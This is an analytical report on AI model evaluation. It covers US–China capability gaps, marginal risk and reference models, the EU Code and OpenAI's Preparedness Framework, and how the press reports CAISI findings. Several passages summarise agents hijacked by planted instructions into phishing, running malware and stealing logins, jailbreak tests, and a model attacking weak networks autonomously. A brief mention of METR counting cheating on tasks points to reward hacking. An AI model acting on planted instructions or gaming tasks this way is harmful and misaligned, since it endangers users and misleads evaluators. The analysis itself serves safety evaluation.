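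The criticism about missing data on CTF-Archive Diamond is fair. CAISI used the IRT model to estimate V4 Pro's score of 32% from a subset of the 285 tasks, but did not say how large the subset was or how it chose the tasks. A random subset would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it. If V4 Pro's true score were 46%, the same as Opus 4.6's, the gap between their weighted averages would fall from 7.7 to 4.9 points. V4 Pro would then have roughly 870 points on CAISI's scale, still well below Opus 4.6's 999. The objection to the scoring of ARC-AGI-2 is weaker, because CAISI used the same method for every model.

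The six remaining benchmarks are also poor at separating strong models. On those six, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by only 4 points, compared with 12 on all nine. On four of them, every model in the comparison scores around 90% or more, except GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 87% on GPQA Diamond. Leaving out the three disputed benchmarks would therefore hide real differences along with any unfair ones. A better remedy is to add more difficult tests in each domain, so that no single test counts for a fifth of the result.

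Brand also points to the ECI, on which he sees open models trailing closed ones by three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Lambert thinks the gap is larger. Evidence from private benchmarks supports Lambert, but Brand can reply that the open models may have been hosted badly or run with scaffolds that don't suit them. Neither has published a test that would settle the question. Running the best open and closed models on new private tasks, each with its preferred scaffold, would come closest to settling it.

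### Trend lines and the widening gap

Brand and Lambert also read CAISI's May chart as showing that the gap is widening. In its text, CAISI says only that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. The impression of widening comes from the chart's two diverging trend lines.

According to the July report, CAISI counts a model as a frontier model if its estimated capability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. A Chinese model can therefore be on the Chinese frontier and still be far behind the American frontier. CAISI then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because o1 was the first frontier model built to reason at length before it answers.

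The slope depends on the starting point. Epoch AI's September analysis finds that the frontier rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among earlier models. A previous Epoch analysis estimated from the data when the slope changed. It found a rise of 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before, but the 90% interval for that date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

Selecting only record-setting models also introduces bias. A model is more likely to set a record if it scores too high by chance, and a model slightly better than the record holder may miss the record if it scores too low by chance. Neither country's line is therefore a neutral sample of the models its developers released.

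If the leader's capability rises by b points a year and the follower's by d, the horizontal distance between the lines grows each year by

12 × (1 − d/b) months

If the leader's and follower's slopes are equal, the lag stays constant. If the follower's slope is 20% lower, the lag grows by 2.4 months a year, so a modest error in estimating either slope can make a constant lag appear to grow, or hide real growth.

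The Chinese models in Epoch's September table show how uncertain the slope is. Straight lines through the record-setting ones give these slopes, in ECI points a year:

| First model in the fit | Models up to April 2026 | Models up to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 10.9 | 12.0 |

DeepSeek released V3 nine days after the full version of o1, but V3 was not a reasoning model, so whether it belongs in the fit is debatable. With the US slope at 14 points a year, the top left figure implies that the lag grows by 4.4 months a year, and the bottom right figure implies 1.7 months a year. Including one earlier model and two later ones, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3, removes more than half of the predicted widening.

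All four slopes are below 14, which suggests that China's frontier advanced more slowly over the whole period. The data don't show that the gap will keep growing. Kimi K3, the newest Chinese record-holder in the table, was less than five months behind the first frontier model at its level, a shorter lag than V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 had.

Readers can check the claim using CAISI's July chart. The shaded band around each trend line contains every straight line compatible with the data at the 95% level. If a reader can draw two parallel lines, one that stays inside the American band and one that stays inside the Chinese band, a constant lag also fits the results.

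## Using reference models to judge a new model's impact

A lag of six months describes how far one developer trails another, but not what will change when people get the new model. They may already have one just as capable, or only a much weaker one. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If A stands for everything available now, and R(A) for the harm to expect from it, the marginal risk of a new model m is

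R(A with m) − R(A)

Nobody can measure either term directly, so evaluators usually compare capabilities. They argue that releasing a new model adds little risk if it is no more capable than a reference model people already have. Likewise, a model no better than existing ones will probably add little benefit unless it is cheaper or easier to get.

### What the argument assumes

The tests have to cover the abilities that make a model dangerous. A new model may have an ability that older benchmarks don't test, such as operating a computer through its screen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, recommends assessing such abilities separately, even if the model does worse than its predecessors on traditional benchmarks.

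Testing models one at a time can also miss the risk of using them together. Suppose an attack has two steps. An existing model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and a new model does the reverse. Either model alone completes the attack in 9% of attempts, but an attacker who uses the better model for each step succeeds in 81%. The new model therefore adds a lot of risk, even though its average score is no higher than the existing model's.

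Evaluators also need to know what effects the reference model has had. A year of public use with few known incidents is some evidence that a model does little harm, although much misuse goes unreported. A model released last month has almost no record, and the record of a model available only to selected companies covers only their use.

The models must also have similar access and safeguards. Attackers can still get different products when test conditions are similar, as with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. A company can add a filter to a hosted model or withdraw it after an incident, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Price also matters because an attacker with a fixed budget can make ten times as many attempts with a model that costs a tenth as much.

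Finally, the risk from existing models has to be acceptable. If they already help criminals a great deal, one more similar model may add little risk, but the total is still too high. The small marginal risk is then a reason to do something about all of these models rather than release another.

The comparison must show that the new model is no more capable than the reference model, which is harder than failing to show that it is more capable. The 95% interval for GLM-5.2's one-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on FrontierScience extended up to 9.6 points, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is at most five points better. To make such a claim, an evaluator should choose the largest acceptable increase beforehand and require the whole interval to stay below it. With a limit of five points and the same one-point lead, the test would need nearly five times as many problems.

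### Relative assessments and fixed thresholds

In what the Forum calls a relative capability assessment, evaluators compare a new model with previously evaluated ones to draw conclusions about relative risk. The Forum describes two ways the result can show that the risk is acceptable. The new model may be less capable than a model that its developer already considered safe without safeguards. Or it may be about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe, provided the developer gives the new model similar safeguards.

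A test against a fixed threshold compares a model with a description of a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it helps novices create known threats meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. Rivals' later releases don't affect whether a model meets that description.

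OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra would still have met this threshold if another company had released an equally capable model a week earlier, even though its marginal risk would have been smaller.

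Testing whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold is harder than defining the threshold. OpenAI uses automated tests and sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold. It can follow these tests with deeper work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The Frontier Model Forum describes two methods for this deeper work. In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test whether a model has an ability that most people would need to cause severe harm but currently lack. In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a large part of the harmful process in a safe form, and evaluators measure how much the success rate rises with access to the model.

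Relative assessments are often a quicker substitute for these more demanding methods. If a reference model is far below a threshold, a weaker model must be below it too, provided the tests measure the right abilities. Comparisons become less reliable near the threshold. Suppose experts consider 70% on some test a sign of danger. A new model that scores 45%, against 40% for its reference, is probably safe even if the measurement is off by ten points. The same five-point gain from 64% to 69% doesn't show whether the new model is safe. Many developers therefore decide beforehand what increase in performance, or how much time since the last full assessment, will trigger another one.

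### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The European Union's rules for AI developers include a form of relative assessment. The safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

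Under the Code, a developer can treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. As a rule, the model has been through the Code's full risk assessment, and the result was acceptable.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted for a developer's own models. For someone else's model, the developer needs all the relevant information, including the parameters.
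3. There is no other good reason to think that the model's risk is unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the models is likely to raise the risk. The developer also has to allow for measurement error and missing information.

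A developer whose model qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. It can also skip publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Both exemptions reduce the developer's work, so developers have a reason to interpret the conditions generously. The benchmark condition is the easiest to satisfy, because the developer has considerable freedom to decide which benchmarks are relevant.

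The condition about knowledge rules out most comparisons between companies. Anthropic can't use GPT-5.5 as a safe reference model, even if one of its own models scores lower, because outsiders don't know GPT-5.5's architecture or have its parameters. Open-weight models are easier to examine, but they still have to meet the other conditions. Kimi K3 would be a doubtful choice for cyber risk even though its weights are public, because UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

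These conditions cover most of the argument's assumptions. The Code requires evidence that the reference model's risk is acceptable and that the new model is no more capable. However, lightweight benchmarks may not test the ability that matters, a weakness that every relative assessment shares.

### OpenAI's clause on other developers' releases

The Preparedness Framework also has a section on marginal risk, but it covers the opposite situation, in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Such a release could raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area if it rigorously confirms that this has happened and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce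 the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

The clause has a sensible argument behind it. If anyone can download a model that helps with a certain attack, strict filters on an equally capable OpenAI model inconvenience honest users but prevent little, because attackers can use the downloadable model instead.

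But OpenAI's clause doesn't assume, as the EU Code does, that the reference model's risk is acceptable. The comparison is with a model that lacks adequate safeguards, so a careless release by one company can become a reason for another to be less careful. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this part of the framework when it came out.

The condition that OpenAI must remain more protective gives some protection against a race to the bottom. If every developer followed the same rule and began with equal safeguards, none could be the first to reduce them. But if one developer ignored the rule and weakened its safeguards, the rule would let all the others reduce theirs to just above that level. The condition about overall risk prevents that, and OpenAI itself decides whether it is met. To judge this, OpenAI would need evidence about attackers' behaviour as well as benchmark scores, because an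 attacker blocked by one model doesn't always switch to another, and two poorly protected models are harder to monitor than one.

The clause changes only the safeguards, so a model that reaches High still counts as High, whatever others have released. The text may soon change. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

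### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI used both kinds of argument before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. Filters and usage monitoring can't protect a model that people run themselves, and users can alter its weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI, therefore estimated how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they made a version intended to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared it with closed and open reference models:

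| Reference models | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (closed) | Could the altered gpt-oss reach OpenAI's High threshold? | It did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking (open-weight) | Would the release add much to what people can already download? | It might raise biological capabilities slightly, but would not substantially advance the frontier |

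OpenAI says that these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 is relative, but it leads to a conclusion about a fixed threshold. It follows the Forum's first route, since o3's rating concerned its capability and didn't rely on its safeguards. The difference in access between a closed and an open model therefore matters less than it would in a comparison of two finished products. However, the conclusion depends on the accuracy of o3's rating. If OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous ability in o3, the comparison could have led to the same mistake about gpt-oss.

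The comparison with open-weight models estimates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which depends on when it was released. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 less than four weeks before gpt-oss came out. If OpenAI had released the same model two months earlier, its marginal risk would probably have been higher, because the open-weight models available then were weaker.

OpenAI's comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look riskier. In biology, OpenAI compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered rivals. An attacker could alter the rivals too, so part of any lead would come from the alteration rather than from gpt-oss itself. This makes the finding of a small increase more convincing. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its word "substantially" leaves room for disagreement about how large an increase is acceptable.

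The finding about open-weight models mainly concerns biology, but CAISI's later tests give some independent information on cybersecurity. On Cybench, the ordinary gpt-oss scored almost ten points higher than DeepSeek V3.1. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The result is equally consistent with a modest advance in open-weight cyber capabilities and with no advance.

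### Kimi K3: behind the frontier and still dangerous

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI contains both relative and absolute findings, and either alone will give a reader the wrong impression. In relative terms, Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, completing 17 of 32 steps in the simulated network attack against 28.5 for the strongest US models. The difference was even clearer on ExploitBench, where the US models gained full control of the target program on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities and Kimi K3 on none.

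Kimi K3 could still do harm. It completed a full attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. That conclusion doesn't depend on any reference model. If a stronger US model came out the next day, Kimi K3 would be further behind the frontier, but a small company with poor security would be no safer from Kimi K3.

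The average number of steps also doesn't show how much an attacker can gain by trying again. The strongest US model in earlier tests completed the attack in seven of ten attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, someone who runs it 11 times has a 69% chance of at least one success, about the same as someone who runs the US model once. Repeated failures only used tokens in the simulation, but on a real network they could alert the defenders, and an attacker with one way in may not get 11 attempts.

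One success in ten attempts is a rough basis for any such calculation, since the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 2% to 40%. Applying the result to real companies also takes judgement, because the simulated network had only about 20 hosts and no defenders. Still, the success shows that the model can carry out a long series of attack steps without help, which would be hard to dismiss as luck.

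A new model's marginal risk depends on what attackers could already use, so neither finding is enough to determine it. Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, so it adds some capability for network attacks. UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly released models, all closed-weight, had already completed the simulation, but the public versions of such US models have filters that Kimi K3 lacks. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by eight points, but according to The Decoder, neither model gained full control of a target. The whole lead therefore comes from intermediate steps, which may help a skilled attacker but be of little use to anyone else.

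The assessment doesn't report how far an attacker would get with ordinary hacking tools and no language model. If many criminals can already break into small, badly protected networks, Kimi K3's main effect may be to make attacks cheaper and more frequent. If few can, the model may enable attacks by people who couldn't carry them out before. Scores from other models can't show which of these is the case.

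### A baseline without AI

In biology, researchers have made the comparison that is missing for Kimi K3. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet only. The participants attempted practical laboratory tasks that stood in for work with viruses. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

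Comparing models with one another could not have produced this result. One model may answer 20% more questions on a biology benchmark than another, but if novices fail because they lack practical laboratory skills, neither model may change what they can do, and the difference between the models hardly matters. It is more worrying if two models have identical scores and both help novices a great deal, because evaluators who relied on a relative assessment would conclude that the newer one adds nothing.

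The trial had too few successes to show that language models are useless to novices. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to six in favour of the group with models. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%, so it could easily have missed a doubling.

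Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to the models. The group that used them had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimate that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a model. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a large one. Models could help modestly with individual steps without visibly changing how many people complete the whole sequence, because a person who fails any step fails the sequence.

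The choice of participants and setting also limits the results. Novices may make poor use of a model that would help a trained biologist. The participants worked in a laboratory that was already equipped, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the space and materials. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such a trial therefore removes some of the obstacles attackers face, and that a negative result may reflect the study's design rather than a lack of capability.

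For anyone using the trial today, the most important detail is that it tested models available in mid-2025. Because the trial gives some direct evidence of their effects, these models are better reference models for biology than models with only benchmark scores. If a small new model is no more capable than they were, the trial is a reason to expect the new model to have little effect on novices. The trial can't support the same conclusion about the much stronger models of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them.

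### Risk that rises in small steps

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can miss a large change over time, even when each comparison is careful. Suppose each model is 50 points above the last on CAISI's capability scale, about the size of the uncertain gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. If the first model completes a dangerous task 5% of the time, the second completes it 6.6% of the time, and an evaluator could reasonably call the added risk small. After eight such steps, the total gain is 400 points, which multiplies the odds of success by ten. The newest model then completes the task 34% of the time, but no one has assessed the full increase from 5%.

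METR's time horizons show how quickly small steps can add up. In November 2025, METR cleared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly because it was a small step beyond GPT-5. Its measured horizon was 18% longer than GPT-5's. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about three times as long as GPT-5's, even with all cheating counted as failure, though METR doesn't consider Sol's figure robust and had changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. An argument that was sound for a small step beyond GPT-5 therefore doesn't apply to Sol, even if Sol is only a small step beyond its immediate predecessor.

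The simplest remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed anchor, meaning the same old model each time, as well as with its predecessor. The eighth model in the example would then be judged on all 400 points. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 works this way, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and a Californian law, uses the same baseline for its middle level of biological and chemical risk. The framework's lowest level of cyber risk has no fixed baseline date. That level includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources grow with every open-weight release unless OpenAI excludes such releases.

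Old anchors become harder to use as developers withdraw models and tests become too easy. A 2021 baseline is hard to recreate because trial participants today have search engines that show AI-written answers and years of experience with chatbots. The evaluator has to restrict their tools and estimate any remaining effect. A comparison with 2021 is also of little use for a decision in 2026 if the dangerous help is already freely available, which is the fair point behind OpenAI's clause on other developers. The evaluator should therefore report how the new model differs from both the fixed anchor and what people have now.

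Absolute thresholds also address this problem, because a model that meets the description of High counts as High however small the last step was. But a threshold doesn't register growth below it. In the example, a threshold at 40% would not have stopped any of the eight models, although the success rate had risen almost sevenfold. Adding intermediate levels helps, and so does publishing the estimated distance to the next threshold with each release.

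Companies can also change their thresholds. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, and it announced the rewrite after finding that Astra might have reached that level. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule as it gains experience, but outsiders can't tell whether a revision corrects a flaw in the rule or just accommodates the new model unless the company also publishes how the model would have fared under the old version.

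With cumulative accounting, a developer keeps a running total of the increases it has accepted since its last full assessment. If the limit is 120 points on the scale above and each new model adds 50, the third exceeds the limit and has to go through bottleneck tests or a threat simulation. Measurement errors also combine across steps, so comparing the newest model directly with the last fully assessed one is more precise, if the older model can still be run.

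The EU Code can limit how far small changes between models accumulate, if regulators apply it strictly. These changes accumulate only if each new model becomes the reference for the next. If a safe reference model must have had its own full assessment, a model that qualified for lighter treatment through a comparison can't be the reference for the next one.

None of these methods works well across companies if each company measures only the impact of its own models. Five developers may each correctly conclude that their own release added little to what attackers can do, and all miss the combined effect. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running expensive threat simulations periodically, instead of for every release, to assess the risk from all available models together. A government institute is better placed to do this than any one developer because it can test every developer's models and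 has no release of its own to defend. It could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues each year with the best publicly available models, keep an internet-only group for comparison, and publish how much the difference between the groups has changed since 2025.

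## Reporting a comparison without endorsing a product

A government institute that publishes comparisons has to name commercial products, and some readers will take the names as advice. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 because many readers already knew OpenAI's model, not to recommend buying it. To recommend a model, CAISI would have to know what the buyer needs and compare things like privacy, reliability and support, which it didn't test.

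It is better to name the reference model and give the reason for choosing it, such as "GPT-5.2, which has been in public use since December 2025". Writing "a leading US model" would keep readers from mistaking the comparison for an endorsement, but nobody outside the evaluation could check it.

### What a disclaimer can do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a standard disclaimer for naming products. NIST's *Copyrights & Disclaimers* states that any mention of commercial products on its web pages "is for information only; it does not imply recommendation or endorsement by NIST". In a longer notice for some of its software, NIST adds that the products it names are not necessarily the best available.

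*Use of results or reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits using NIST's results in advertising to suggest that NIST approves of a product. A test result applies only to the item tested, at the time of the test. The rule mainly concerns companies that send instruments to NIST for calibration, but the same caution suits AI models, which developers update far more often than manufacturers redesign instruments such as thermometers.

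These statements give NIST grounds to object if a company uses a mention as advertising, and they protect competitors whose products NIST happened not to use. But readers can still draw their own conclusions from a table of scores, and journalists and politicians rarely repeat the statements.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also included a disclaimer. MeriTalk quotes CAISI as writing that including a model doesn't imply endorsement or assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general". CAISI also warned that its measurements had known methodological limitations, but the press release announcing the results opened very differently.

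### "American AI dominates"

In that CAISI release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that this weakness wasn't only technical and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's own finding was that the best US model outperformed the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for the same models on eight benchmarks, which show how much depends on the words "best US model" (in per cent):

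| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
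| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

GPT-5 leads V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, so "dominates" is a fair description of GPT-5, at least in hacking, where it is about 30 points ahead. The word doesn't describe American AI as a whole, because V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the benchmarks and higher than Opus 4 on three, although one of those leads is only half a point. "Trailing far behind" fits V3.1's hacking results but not its MMLU-Pro score, which is less than a point below GPT-5's.

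The security tests support the word "dangerous" for some uses. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This matters to a company that wants an agent to read its email. But the release doesn't give the underlying rates, so "12 times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

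The tests don't support the extension to "foreign AI", because CAISI had tested only three models, all from one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Others generalised in the same way. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said the evaluation confirmed that Chinese models "are easier to subvert", according to Axios. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, and found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack the model. GLM-5.2 also refused most overtly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. It still held out for less time than the US closed models against attacks tailored to each model, so Kaushik's claim was partly right, but not every Chinese developer's models were as vulnerable as DeepSeek's.

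"Shortsighted" is a judgement about policy, which no benchmark could confirm or refute. The same is true of how some members of Congress used the results. According to Axios, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking results are relevant to that decision, but a government would also want to know where DeepSeek stores users' data, which the findings in the release don't cover.

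CAISI's release said that DeepSeek lagged in adoption, but the findings listed below that claim gave it little support. The only figure was a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January 2025. Better evidence came in December. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and under 5% as many as gpt-oss, an American model. This means gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month.

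### How findings change in the press

Some news reports left out details that CAISI had included. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* says that OpenAI and Anthropic beat Chinese models across 19 benchmarks. CAISI had written "almost every benchmark" and counted only 13 of the 19 as performance benchmarks. Ticong (2025) writes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the study found DeepSeek slower than some American rivals, but none of the key findings in CAISI's release concerns speed.

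Percentages are also easy to misreport. CAISI found that a US model cost 35% less than a comparable DeepSeek model, which makes DeepSeek's about 54% more expensive (1 / 0.65 = 1.54), but MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. MeriTalk also wrote that DeepSeek was 20% behind in its ability to solve tasks, although CAISI's "over 20% more tasks" applied only to software and hacking. CAISI's phrase is ambiguous because it could mean a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, which was a lead of 12 percentage points. Publishing both models' scores would have prevented this confusion.

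Evaluators can make exaggeration harder by putting the limits of a finding into the sentence people are most likely to quote. For example, "The best US model we tested scored higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in hacking and software" is short enough for a headline writer to use and hard to turn into a claim about all foreign AI. An institute that wants readers to trust its measurements should also put political statements in a separate release.

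### Hedges that tell the reader something

CAISI worded its claims more carefully in later evaluations. In December 2025 it wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking "was the most capable" Chinese model at its release. In May 2026 it called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated to date, a claim its own tests could support. In July it wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and its comparisons with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 appeared under the words "According to CAISI's set of evaluations".

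The second hedge is more useful because readers can see from it that a different set of tests could give a different answer. From "probably" alone, they can't tell why CAISI was unsure. CAISI may have meant that it hadn't tested every rival, or that the scores were too close. Both are possible, since V4 Pro is the only other open-weight model in the main results table and is slightly ahead of GLM-5.2 on PortBench.

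CAISI also hedges twice when it writes in the summary that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. It had reason to be cautious, because it tried public attacks on four kinds of malicious task but its tailored attacks on only one. It could have written that GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack and that the evidence on tailored attacks was limited.

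The assessment of GLM-5.2 places Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's results and comments on the differences, so readers can see which statements come from the seller.

In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI warns that the censorship scores aren't directly comparable with those from September, because it had added questions and changed what counted as a match. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A reader who compared the 26% with a September score for DeepSeek might see a difference that came only from the new questions. CAISI handled this well by showing scores for DeepSeek's two R1 models on the expanded test, which gives readers a valid comparison. The warning would be easier to find beside the key findings than at the end of a figure caption.

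### Who has an interest in the result

Developers want their new models to look good, and this shows in the tables they publish at launch. Their testing methods also change for ordinary reasons. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and later models on all 500. It averaged Opus 4.5's score over 5 attempts without reasoning and Opus 4.6's over 25 attempts with reasoning. Reasoning can raise a score, so part of the apparent progress between the two models may come from that setting.

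Governments also have an interest in how models compare. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI's tasks since June 2025 have included assessing adversaries' AI systems, representing US interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. An office with that mandate has a reason to welcome bad results for Chinese models, but some of its published findings favor them. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than its US reference model on most benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 withstood the public hijacking attacks.

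Bias is harder to detect in what an institute leaves unpublished. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions more than 40 completed evaluations under agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. The detailed assessments of DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all target Chinese models and use US models only as references. Readers of these assessments learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of unreleased American ones.

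Publication has since become less certain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out in July, so the stop either didn't cover Chinese models or had exceptions. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and money. The Associated Press doesn't describe any case of someone changing a result.

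Independent evaluators also depend on companies for access and free credits. Only a developer can provide a closed model with its filters switched off, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. Without free credits, a small institute may be unable to pay for runs as expensive as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator who accepts such help can still do honest work, but readers should know what each company gave and whether it could review or block the text.

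Licence terms can also prevent evaluators from publishing results. The best-known examples are DeWitt clauses in some commercial database licences, which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's permission. They are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. If sellers give permission only for flattering results, the published comparisons will favour their products even if every number is correct. Confidentiality agreements for early access can have the same effect. Evaluators should read the terms for each model before they start, keep a copy, and tell readers which models they left out because of those terms. Open-weight models pose less of a problem, though their licences also need reading.

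### The case for outside auditors with two setups

An outside auditor could remove some of these problems by testing every company's models with the same methods. The auditor would receive each new model about a week before launch, run it once in a standard setup and once with the company's own tools, and publish both results on the day of release. Readers need both, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. An auditor who has promised both results in advance can't publish only the more flattering one, as a developer could.

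Euro NCAP's independent crash-test ratings, published since 1997, are a precedent. Carmakers, who take part voluntarily, at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests several times since and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. The analogy is limited because a company can change a hosted model after the test, so the auditor would need to repeat a few tasks after launch.

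Independence is harder to secure because, as the Associated Press points out, AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An auditor could survive losing one company's goodwill if it had several funders, none of them essential and none with a seat on its board. Large customers could help by requiring an outside test before they sign a contract. Even then, the company-specific run would depend on tools that the company had chosen and tuned, so it would not be a neutral measurement.

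### What to disclose

Reporting standards already cover much of what readers need. STREAM, a 2025 standard for chemical and biological tests in developers' reports, asks how the testers built and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise recommends baselines in its 2026 guide. In a comparison, every item has to cover the reference models as well as the target. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is among the more open ones, and it still leaves gaps:

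| What to disclose | Why readers need it | What CAISI disclosed for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
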